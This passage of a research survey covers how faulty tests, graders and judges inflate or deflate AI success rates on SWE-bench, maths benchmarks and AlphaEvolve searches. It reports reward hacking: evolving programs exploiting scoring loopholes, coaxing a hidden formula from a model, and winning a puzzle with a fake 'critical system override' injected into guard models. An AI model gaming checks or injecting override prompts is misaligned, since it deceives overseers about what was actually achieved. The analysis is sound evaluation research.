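The agents in METR's study submitted one patch per issue and received no review feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. It expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. More sampling might not help, because a model without information about a project's conventions will probably break them in most of its outputs.

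The review was also less realistic than it could have been. METR had restored old versions of the projects, on which the usual automatic tests no longer ran, so the maintainers had to judge the code by reading it. METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less suspicious of bugs. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which were already part of the projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the models look worse by comparison.

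Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and current models are far stronger. It is unclear from the data whether the gap between the maintainers' adjusted scores and the test scores is growing or shrinking. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 points per year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had set a record on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1.

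### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines tasks instead of patches. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

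In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. The tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the issue with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

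OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would have serious faults. The audit also provides little evidence about false acceptances, because o3 would have consistently passed any task whose tests accept almost anything, and that task would not have been in the sample.

METR's maintainers found much less evidence of overly strict tests than OpenAI's engineers did. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found an acceptable one for only 1 issue. METR had not chosen these patches at random, and with so few issues the true share could be as high as 19%. The two reviews also counted different things, since OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers had to find a rejected patch that met their own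 quality standards.

Strict tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added the parameter in version 4.1.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

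OpenAI's February article recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. By then, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

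An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

| Share of all 731 tasks | AI agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Low-coverage tests as the main problem | 4.1% | 9.4% |

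Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Tests have low coverage when they check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The two reviews found this problem in about 30 and 69 tasks, respectively. They disagreed more about this category than any other, partly because the engineers more often gave a task several labels.

Both percentages exclude any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. The filter may be especially likely to miss low-coverage tests, because its evidence included failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

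A smaller audit found a similar imbalance. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own automated checks, of which 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. False rejections may be more common there, but they are also easier to notice because someone has a reason to look into them.

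### Why strict tests and low-coverage tests have opposite effects

An overly strict test lowers the true acceptance rate t, while a low-coverage test raises the false acceptance rate f. The invented example below shows how each affects repeated sampling. The generator solves the task 20% of the time, and the program samples up to ten patches and returns the first one the test accepts.

| Tests | t | f | Program returns a patch | Patch is returned and correct | Patch is returned and wrong |
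|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 0% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| Overly strict | 10% | 0% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Low coverage | 100% | 30% | 99.7% | 45% | 54% |
| Both faults | 10% | 30% | 95% | 7% | 88% |

A benchmark would report the fourth column as the success rate. With strict tests, this rate is far below what the generator can do, but every patch the program returns is correct, and allowing more samples would find more correct patches. With low-coverage tests, the rate is almost perfect, although more than half of the returned patches are wrong. Allowing more samples would not help, because the program has nearly always stopped by the tenth sample.

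The last row shows that the two faults do not cancel out for the user, because the strict part of the test rejects most correct patches and the search continues until an incorrect one passes. Across a benchmark, however, false rejections on some tasks can offset false acceptances on others, so the average score may look about right even when many individual results are wrong.

Datacurve, a company whose DeepSWE benchmark competes with SWE-Bench Pro, tried to measure both error rates. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had a language model judge whether the agents' patches solved them. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. These results depend on the accuracy of the judge, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in them.

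*Veritas* (2026) tested DeepSWE's checks more harshly by removing one piece of the reference patch and running the checks on the rest. On 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete patch still passed. Some of the missing pieces may have been inessential. The result can also be compatible with Datacurve's 0.3%, which covers only mistakes that agents actually made. A generator that often leaves fixes unfinished could have a much higher false acceptance rate on the same tests.

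### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning, step by step, in mathematics solutions that answer matching had accepted. The problems came from MATH, from three years of the AIME contest, and from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The reviewers ignored slips that did not affect the answer, and looked for four kinds of serious fault:

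- a jump in reasoning, where the solution leaves out essential steps
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption
- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, such as misreading a definition

One problem asks for a whole number b in an expansion of the cube root of 2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly worked out that b is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It then miscalculated the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847. Both round down to 3, so the solution passed the answer check.

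In another accepted solution, Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps, such as "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula", without carrying out any of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245. The answer might have come from memory, a lucky guess or unwritten reasoning, and a reader cannot tell which from the text.

Wang and colleagues compared the automatic and human scores at sample counts of up to 256, using a reward model to choose among the solutions. Both scores generally rose with more samples, but the gap between them remained. The share of accepted solutions that had faulty reasoning was larger on harder problems, and larger for general models than for models trained on mathematics. On AIME problems, this share was higher for Llama-3.1-70B than for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model less than a fortieth of its size.

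When only the final answer counted, coverage was far higher than the accuracy of the reward model's choices. Once reviewers removed solutions with faulty reasoning, coverage fell more than selection accuracy did, and the gap shrank considerably. Part of the wide gap that earlier experiments on MATH found between generating a correct answer and selecting one may therefore come from solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

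Wang and colleagues note that they did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their human-reviewed samples were small. They tried to replace the reviewers with language models, but even GPT-4o detected the faults poorly.

Whether a solution with the right number but a faulty method counts as an error depends on its use. It is adequate for an engineer who needs only the number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method or a developer who plans to train another model on the accepted solutions.

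### Answers that took more attempts

Rao and colleagues reviewed Qwen3-8B's solutions and found that errors were more common where acceptance had taken more attempts. The table also gives the language-model judges' results for every group.

| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians (100 solutions per group) | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
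| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (1,000 per group) | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (1,000 per group) | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The first judge flagged roughly half as many solutions as the mathematicians did, and the second roughly a quarter. These proportions varied fairly little between groups, so a language model judge may be good enough to show that errors become more common with more attempts, even if it badly underestimates how common they are.

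The first group includes only problems with one accepted and one rejected solution among their first two, so the 28% error share does not describe easy problems in general. Rao and colleagues left out problems where both passed, and the error share on those is probably lower.

Most of the errors were probably in the reasoning, since the automated check had already matched the final answers. The judges were told to fail a solution with a serious gap in its argument even if the answer was right. In one example, a Llama model had to find the whole-number part of √2 and the reciprocal of its decimal part. Its solution calculated the reciprocal as about 2.42, continued with several steps of unrelated words, and ended with the accepted answer, 2.414. The stored answer was also faulty, because it gave only the second value.

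### How the reviewers' standards compare with hidden tests

METR's maintainers read the code instead of running it, and asked whether they would want it in their project. A maintainer can reject a patch for being hard to maintain, even if it works on every possible input. They can also miss a bug that one more test would have caught, especially when they can't run the code. Human review and larger test suites therefore find different faults, so a patch that passes one may fail the other.

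*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes written by AI agents and merged by maintainers. Nine of them brought no significant gain in speed or made the program slower. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown the maintainers that the fixes worked.

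Experts in mathematics may also require more than a correct solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened attempts at 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and human experts then evaluated the results. The project classified 13 problems as addressed, but eight already had solutions in the literature, so only five of the solutions seemed to be new. An automated check of the proofs alone could not have identified which solutions were new.

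People and automated checks can agree closely when they apply the same narrow standard. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compared an automated check of scientific computing tasks with a blinded human review of 200 cases. Measured against the human judgements, the check's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 2%. This agreement was far closer than METR found, but the reviewers judged whether an output was valid, not whether a maintainer would want it.

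### What disagreement between reviewers does to the estimates

Reviewers make mistakes too, and they apply different standards. Let d be the probability that a reviewer rejects a bad output, and w the probability that a reviewer wrongly rejects a good one. The share of bad outputs is then

true share = (share rejected − w) / (d − w)

METR's adjustment is equivalent to this formula with w = 32%, the rate at which the maintainers rejected human patches, and d = 100%. The maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing AI patches, so the formula gives the 42% calculated above. But maintainers who reject about a third of good patches by mistake probably also accept some bad ones. If they catch 90% of the bad patches, the true share of bad patches among the passing AI patches rises to 49%, and if they catch 80%, it rises to 59%.

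Some of the human patches may really have fallen short of the projects' current standards. In that case w is below 32%, and more of the AI patches were bad than the adjustment suggests. The adjustment could also err in the other direction if maintainers are harsher on code that they suspect an AI wrote. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed automatic tests. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. METR did not tell maintainers who had written the patches, but acknowledges that they could sometimes have guessed.

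The human baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted share of bad patches would be about 27% at the lower end and 50% at the upper end. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

Differences between individual reviewers may also affect the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could come from weaker tests, higher standards in that project or one strict reviewer.

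For the mathematics solutions, disagreement between reviewers affects the level of the estimated error shares more than the trend across the three groups. The review was blinded, so a strict reviewer would have raised the error share in all three. If the mathematicians caught 90% of bad solutions and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, the true shares would be about 23%, 31% and 49%, a steeper rise than they reported. Only one mathematician read each solution, so how often they would have disagreed is unknown.

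## Case reports and models of repeated search against the same oracle

In most of the studies so far, the candidates for a task were independent samples. Many newer systems instead show the generator its earlier candidates and their scores, so that each round builds on the last. This can produce candidates that independent sampling would almost never reach. Suppose a candidate differs from the starting program by six particular changes, and the generator makes each change one time in ten. An independent sample contains all six about once in a million. If each change raises the score and the search keeps every improvement, finding all six takes about 24 samples on average. The same arithmetic applies whether the six changes produce a correct solution or a wrong one that the oracle overrates.

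Feedback from an exact oracle does not harm the search. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, tested this on small logic programs with seven operations, each AND, OR or XOR. The search had to find a program that matched a hidden table of outputs. For each candidate, the oracle either accepted it or returned an input on which it was wrong. Trying the candidates in a fixed order took 1,094 checks on average. Skipping every candidate that contradicted an earlier reply reduced the average to 10.4. Both methods found the same program, because a true counterexample never rules out a correct candidate. A faulty oracle can rule out correct candidates, and its scores can lead the search towards candidates that it wrongly scores highly.

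### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses scores to improve programs over many rounds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the loop:

1. A user writes a scoring program, supplies a few simple starting programs and can add advice to the prompt.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and puts them in a prompt.
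3. A language model writes altered versions of them.
4. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a numerical score.
5. The high-scoring versions join the pool of programs, and the loop returns to step 2.

For most problems, each evolving program was a search method rather than a direct statement of a solution. It had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one call to the language model could lead to tests of millions of possible solutions. This gets more out of each expensive call but also gives the search many more chances to hit a fault in the scoring. With thousands of calls per problem, the scoring program may score billions of solutions, so a fault that affects one in a billion can matter.

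### Results on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of points, that is as good as possible by some numerical measure. The system matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The paper gives no exact totals, but its descriptions of individual problems report improvements on about 23, depending on what counts as an improvement.

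AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. It also placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 and spent months looking for a set of 112. Some gains were tiny, including one in the eighth decimal place, and mathematicians soon surpassed others. AlphaEvolve did poorly on a problem about sequences of plus and minus signs, where the longest valid sequence has 1,160 terms. It reached 200 terms without advice and 380 with a useful property suggested in the prompt.

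### Faults in the scoring that the search exploited

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs scored well by exploiting loopholes instead of solving the problem.

One loophole came from errors in numerical integration. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that maximized a certain ratio of integrals, which the scoring program estimated. The search always ended with highly irregular functions whose estimated integrals were badly wrong, which gave them impossibly high scores. The team did not rerun the problem, but if they did, they would allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems.

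Another loophole was in the specification. The task was to find the lowest possible density of triangles in a network for every density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and the scoring program plotted them as points on a graph, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true curve arches upwards in places, so a straight line between two points can pass through combinations of densities that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, and the area fell below the proven minimum. The team then replaced the straight lines with a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, which are bounds that hold for every network. With the new scoring, the search converged on the known solution.

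In a third case, the weak part was a language model. The evolving programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a cheap model that had access to it. The model was told never to reveal the function, but some wordings led it to repeat the formula. Soon the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest. The team then limited the replies to "yes" or "no" and treated anything else as "yes". This worked better, but the cheap model often got harder questions wrong, and the final program was less reliable than the team had hoped.

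An oracle that scores correct solutions too low can also push a search towards cheating. In a logic puzzle, the evolving program had to find a $110 prize by questioning guards, some of whom lied. Cheap language models played the guards. The search found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Simpler wording raised this to $94. Later versions tried to manipulate the models, and the winning one earned the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" that required every guard to tell the truth.

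The team could recognise the first two exploits because their scores were better than any valid solution could achieve. On an open problem, a slightly inflated score could look like a discovery, so the team added safeguards in advance for some problems. For instance, two nearly parallel cylinders may touch only at a great distance, where rounding errors could distort the score. The scoring program therefore required all contacts to lie inside a fixed cube. For another problem, the program evaluated polynomials at a limited number of points during the search, and the team rechecked the final polynomials at more points.

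A search can also miss the goal even when every score is accurate. In one case, the model was prompted for a method of tiling square grids of every size, but the scoring program tested only sizes that were perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal on those sizes and inconsistent on others.

Georgiev and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in exploits, so these cases establish that it happens but not how often.

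### A fast check for the search and an exact one for the result

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, September 2025) used AlphaEvolve with separate checks for the search and the final result. One of its problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to solve it exactly, so they try to prove how close an efficient method can come. Such a proof can rest on a "gadget", a small network with special properties, and a better gadget gives a stronger theorem. Earlier work had proved that approximating the best division to within a factor of 0.9883 is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method can do it. AlphaEvolve's gadget lowered this factor to 0.987.

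A brute-force check of a gadget tries every way of assigning its nodes to the four groups, which means about 275 billion assignments for the final, 19-node gadget. The team therefore also used AlphaEvolve to write a faster check. The biggest challenge was rejecting versions that were fast because they were wrong. Each version had to give the right scores on a varied set of test networks, and a language-model judge had to certify its code. Either filter alone let wrong versions through, but human inspection suggested that the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow to score the larger test networks, so the team used scores from versions that had already passed. An undetected error in one version could therefore have carried over to the next.

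The final version of the fast check was 10,000 times as fast as brute force. It took about a second for a gadget with 19 nodes, which implies about three hours by brute force. The team used the fast check during the search but verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force method (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025, *AI as a research partner*). This verification would have exposed any gadget that the fast check overrated. If the fast check underrated a good gadget, the search might have missed a stronger theorem, but the published theorems would still be correct.

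An exact final check cannot supply a correct answer if the search has not found one. When the search kept exploiting the numerical integration, such a check would have rejected every result and left the team with no answer. An inexact final check also has to stay outside the search loop. If a program revises its candidates until a larger test suite accepts one, it is searching against that suite too and can exploit its gaps.

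### More chances for the same wrong candidate

Some oracles do not always give the same verdict. A language-model judge or a flaky test may reject a candidate once and accept it the next time, so a loop that resubmits rejected candidates gives each wrong one several chances. If three independent checks each accept a wrong candidate with probability 1/4, the probability that at least one accepts it is

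1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%

Lu uses this example to contrast retrying with a majority vote. The table's values hold if each check accepts a correct candidate with probability 3/4. The last column applies the odds formula to a task with a 10% solve rate.

| Rule | Correct candidates accepted (t) | Wrong candidates accepted (f) | t/f | Accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
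| One check | 75% | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| Any of three checks accepts | 98% | 58% | 1.7 | 16% |
| Majority of three accepts | 84% | 16% | 5.4 | 38% |
| All three accept | 42% | 2% | 27 | 75% |

Rerunning a failed check until it passes amounts to the second rule, which makes accepted answers less reliable than a single check does. The other two rules improve reliability, but only if the verdicts on the same candidate are independent. A scoring program with a fixed fault accepts the same exploit every time, so all four rules would accept it.

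### An error budget for a whole run

Lu also proposes a limit on the total risk of error in a run that makes many selections. Suppose an agent repeatedly proposes a new version of itself, and a check decides whether the new version replaces the current one. There are at most M such decisions, including rejections. Suppose also that, whatever has happened earlier in the run, decision i has a probability of at most δᵢ of accepting a version that is not a real improvement. Then

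P(at least one false selection) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_M

With 1,000 decisions, limiting the risk of each to 0.005% keeps the total risk at or below 5%, even if the decisions are not independent. A limit of 5% on each would guarantee nothing about the total.

Repeated checks can achieve such low limits under strict conditions. If a single check accepts any given bad version with probability at most 1/3, and the checks are independent, a majority of N checks accepts it with probability at most e^(−N/18). To keep the total risk below δ, it is enough to use an odd number of checks with

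N ≥ 18 × ln(M/δ)

For a total risk of 5%, this means 97 checks per decision in a run of 10 decisions, 137 in a run of 100 and 179 in a run of 1,000. The number of checks per decision grows slowly because each extra check reduces the error bound by a constant factor.

The limit must hold for every bad version the search might propose, which is a difficult condition to meet. An oracle with a low average false acceptance rate can still accept one particular exploit every time, and a search guided by its scores may well find that exploit. Lu notes that good average accuracy is not enough, and that rerunning a judge with new randomness does not correct for overfitting to a benchmark that the program reuses.

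One way to meet the condition is to compare the old and new versions on fresh test cases at every decision, with an allowance for differences between the tests and real use. This can take a lot of data. Suppose the score difference on each case lies between −1 and 1, and the chance of overestimating the average difference by 0.1 or more must be at most 0.005% per decision. Meeting that limit with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, takes about 2,000 new cases per decision, or 2 million for a run of 1,000 decisions. The budget is a mathematical result, and Lu has not tested it on self-improving language models.

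### Wrong answers as training data

Errors that pass the check can persist after a run if developers train a later model on the accepted outputs. Stroebl and colleagues hypothesized that such errors affect training, but their experiments measured only answer selection. Later studies support parts of this hypothesis. Rao and colleagues found many errors in the kind of solutions that developers select for training. The DeepSeek proofs that exploited a bug in Lean suggest that a model can learn to repeat whatever a faulty check rewards.

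Neither study isolates the effect of the wrong answers. A direct test would train two copies of a model on equal numbers of outputs, one on outputs the oracle accepted and the other only on accepted outputs that also passed a reference check. Comparing the copies on new tasks would measure how much harm the accepted errors did.

### Archives that fill with errors

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, an oracle checks them, the accepted ones go into an archive, and the model retrains on the archive. The aim is to discover new knowledge, so a correct answer that is already in the archive adds nothing. The error share among new entries therefore depends on m, the probability that a sample is both correct and new, instead of on the solve rate. If u is the probability that a sample is wrong, then

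error share among new entries ≈ fu / (tm + fu)

The approximation holds when a batch rarely contains the same new discovery twice. As the easy discoveries run out, m falls, but f and u may stay the same. The table shows the effect for t = 100%, f = 1% and u = 50%.

| Chance that a sample is correct and new (m) | Error share among new entries | Highest f for an error share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
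| 1% | 33% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.022% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap" because progress makes the same oracle less adequate. The formula may overstate the problem for some archives, since it counts a wrong entry each time the oracle accepts it. If the same few errors recur, removing duplicates would lower the error share.

Retraining can then make the errors more common. In their simplified model, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an archived entry, whether correct or wrong, relative to an alternative outside the archive by e^η, where η is the strength of the reinforcement. If η is 0.5 and the two start out equally likely, the entry is about 150 times as likely as the alternative after ten rounds.

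"Anchoring" limits this growth by pulling each new model partly back towards a fixed original. If the strength of the pull, λ, is 0.25, the advantage in the example levels off at e^(η/λ), or about 7 times. But anchoring does not remove wrong entries from the archive or prevent the oracle from accepting new ones.

These results are mathematical, and Avestimehr and colleagues note that their retraining model does not represent the full dynamics of training a neural network. AlphaEvolve does not retrain its language model between rounds, but its pool of programs has a similar role because high-scoring programs appear in later prompts. An exploit with an impossibly high score can therefore become the starting point for further candidates. The integration case fits this pattern but does not test the formulas.

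Agents that see one another's accepted work could spread errors in a similar way. If many copied the same wrong answer, a vote among them might select it.

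## Trials of ways to reduce accepted errors on a fixed budget

A team with a fixed budget can spend it on more samples, a better check, or labelled examples for measuring how good the check is. Some of the measures below reduce accepted errors, and others only reduce the number of samples needed.

| Measure | False acceptance rate on a task | Error share among accepted answers | Samples or checks needed |
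|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first acceptance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer |
| Skipping tasks that look hard | Unchanged | Lower | Fewer |
| Stricter threshold | Lower | Usually lower | More |
| Stronger tests | Lower | Lower if the new tests are sound | More |
| Second oracle that must also accept | Lower | Usually lower | More |
| Reference check on doubtful candidates | Lower | Lower | More |

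### Measuring the oracle

To choose between these measures, a team needs to measure its oracle's error rates against a reference check. To show with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is below f, the team must test the oracle on about 3/f wrong candidates and see it reject all of them, because an oracle with rate f has only a 5% chance of rejecting that many in a row. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 wrong candidates, or about 9,500 if the oracle accepts one of them.

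On hard tasks, labelling takes less work than you would expect from these numbers. Nearly every candidate is wrong, so labellers need to examine only the few that the oracle accepted and a random sample of the rest.

The 3/f rule assumes independent candidates. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that one oracle's errors are correlated across answers to the same prompt, although differences in difficulty between prompts could explain part of this. If a team collects 100 wrong candidates on each of 60 tasks and the correlation within a task is 0.1, the 6,000 candidates carry about as much information as 550 independent ones, so the bound is only about 0.5%. A few candidates from each of many tasks would give a tighter bound.

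Measuring the share of accepted answers that are wrong takes fewer labels. Finding no errors in about 60 accepted answers shows that this share is below 5%, but only for a similar mix of tasks.

A team has to measure f again when it changes the generator, because f can change greatly, as it did between Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o on HumanEval. Old data can also be misleading about solve rates. Iyengar used a few of the 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified to forecast how many issues a larger group would solve together. When those few were the oldest systems, every forecasting method predicted far too few.

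### More solutions or more checks?

A judge that reasons about a solution can use more computing than the generator used to write it. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared a majority vote over many solutions with a judge that scores fewer solutions several times each. If one check takes λ times as many tokens as one solution, the compute for S solutions with V checks each is proportional to

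S × (1 + λV)

Their main judge was a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained on GPT-4o's explanations of why solutions were right or wrong. Each check took twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2), so one solution with 32 checks took as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

On MATH, the judge beat the vote when both used the same number of solutions, but the vote did better on small budgets when both used the same amount of compute. The judge needed 8 times as much compute to match the vote, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, judging its own solutions to the 2025 AIME, needed 4 times as much compute to match the vote and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. The judge helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is less likely to be the most common one.

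Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a budget C once it is large enough for the judge to be worthwhile:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With 100 times as much compute, this means about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each.

### A planner that starts with a labelled pilot

Iyengar argues that no fixed rule of this kind works everywhere, and proposes a planner called SPLIT that chooses from measurements:

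1. The team draws a pilot, usually 32 candidates per task from each generator, and records which are correct and which the oracle accepts.
2. The planner estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often the oracle errs. Some versions let the error rates vary with the task.
3. It lists the configurations that the budget allows. Each one specifies the generators, the number of candidates, and either the number of judge calls or the acceptance threshold.
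4. It predicts the success rate of each configuration from the success formula and picks the highest.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks and tested the chosen configuration on the other half. The table gives the regret, which is how many percentage points the chosen configuration fell below the best one in hindsight, averaged over several budgets. "Fixed exponents" is Iyengar's adaptation of the rule from Singhi and colleagues. The simulated oracle accepted 90% of correct candidates and, on average, 10% of wrong ones.

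| Rule | MATH, simulated oracle | CodeContests, simulated oracle | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, judges | GPQA, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Planner assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Fixed exponents | 11.95 | 0.78 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 | – | – |
| One judge call per candidate | – | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
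| Nine judge calls per candidate | – | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The planner was never far from the best choice, but two rules' 12-point losses on MATH exaggerate its advantage. Both rules used Llama-3-70B, and the smallest budgets did not cover a single sample from it, so the rules returned nothing. The planner instead drew three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. A person following either rule would presumably have switched to the smaller model too. Singhi and colleagues also studied only one generator at a time, so their rule was not meant to choose between models.

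In other settings, a fixed rule did about as well as the planner. The fixed exponents did slightly better than the planner on CodeContests with the simulated oracle and on MATH-500. With the public tests of CodeContests, the planner's small lead over the strongest model could be due to chance. The strongest model beat the planner by about half a point when all models had the same price per token or the price rose only with the square root of model size. The planner's clearest advantage was on GPQA, where extra judge calls helped and the fixed rules made too few or too many.

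The second row shows that ignoring shared failures overstates the gain from mixing models. On 38 of the 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B both succeed less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, mixing the two models would add 5 points to coverage. The actual gain was 1.6 points, and the planner's estimate was 2.4.

The planner can choose a good configuration even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but most of the error was common to all configurations and did not change their order. The regret figures do not account for the pilot, which needed about 2,000 labelled candidates per generator on MATH. That may be worthwhile for a system that will run for months, but not for a few dozen tasks.

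### Thresholds and the number of attempts

Because the planner counts an abstention as a failure, it ignores the harm that a wrong answer does, and its choices can increase accepted errors. In Iyengar's test on SWE-bench Verified, for example, the planner had to set the minimum score, from 0 to 1, that a language model must give an agent's patch for the program to keep it.

With a single attempt, the share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the threshold of 0.5 kept only about 77% of the correct patches. No check could have raised this rate under this scoring. The success rate with one attempt is tp, where p is the chance that a patch is correct and t is the chance that the check accepts a correct patch, so it cannot exceed p.

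The result looks different if wrong patches do harm. In an invented example, the check might also accept a quarter of the wrong patches.

| One attempt per issue | Correct patch | Wrong patch | No patch | Average score if a wrong patch costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 32.5% | 67.5% | 0% | −0.35 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 25.1% | 16.9% | 58.0% | 0.08 |

For every 100 issues, the threshold removes about 51 wrong patches and loses 7.4 correct ones. It is worth using if the harm from a wrong patch is more than about 15% of the benefit from a correct one.

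With more attempts, stricter thresholds worked better even when wrong patches carried no penalty, because a later correct patch could replace one that the check had rejected. The planner chose no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onward. Its average regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for picking a patch at random. A version that used the same error rates for every issue had a regret of 2.36, because it chose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts. With 16 attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch solved more issues than the best threshold did, by 4.4 points, but that method never abstains.

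In Iyengar's simulation with the public tests of CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted output saved 5% of a budget of 4 units per task and 25% of a budget of 256. One unit covers one sample from the 8-billion-parameter model. At the largest budget, the success rate was 15.2% with early stopping and 15.3% without. The savings were limited because most of the tasks were never solved by any model, so the search on them usually used the whole budget.

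Using the saved samples on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a point on average, but the extra answers come from the tasks where an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong.

### Stronger tests

Adding tests can reduce false acceptances. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that if the patches are already written and the tests give consistent results, a larger suite will accept the same patches or fewer. The newly rejected patches are faulty only if the new tests are right about what the program should do. This reasoning does not apply if the generator receives the test results, because it may then produce different patches.

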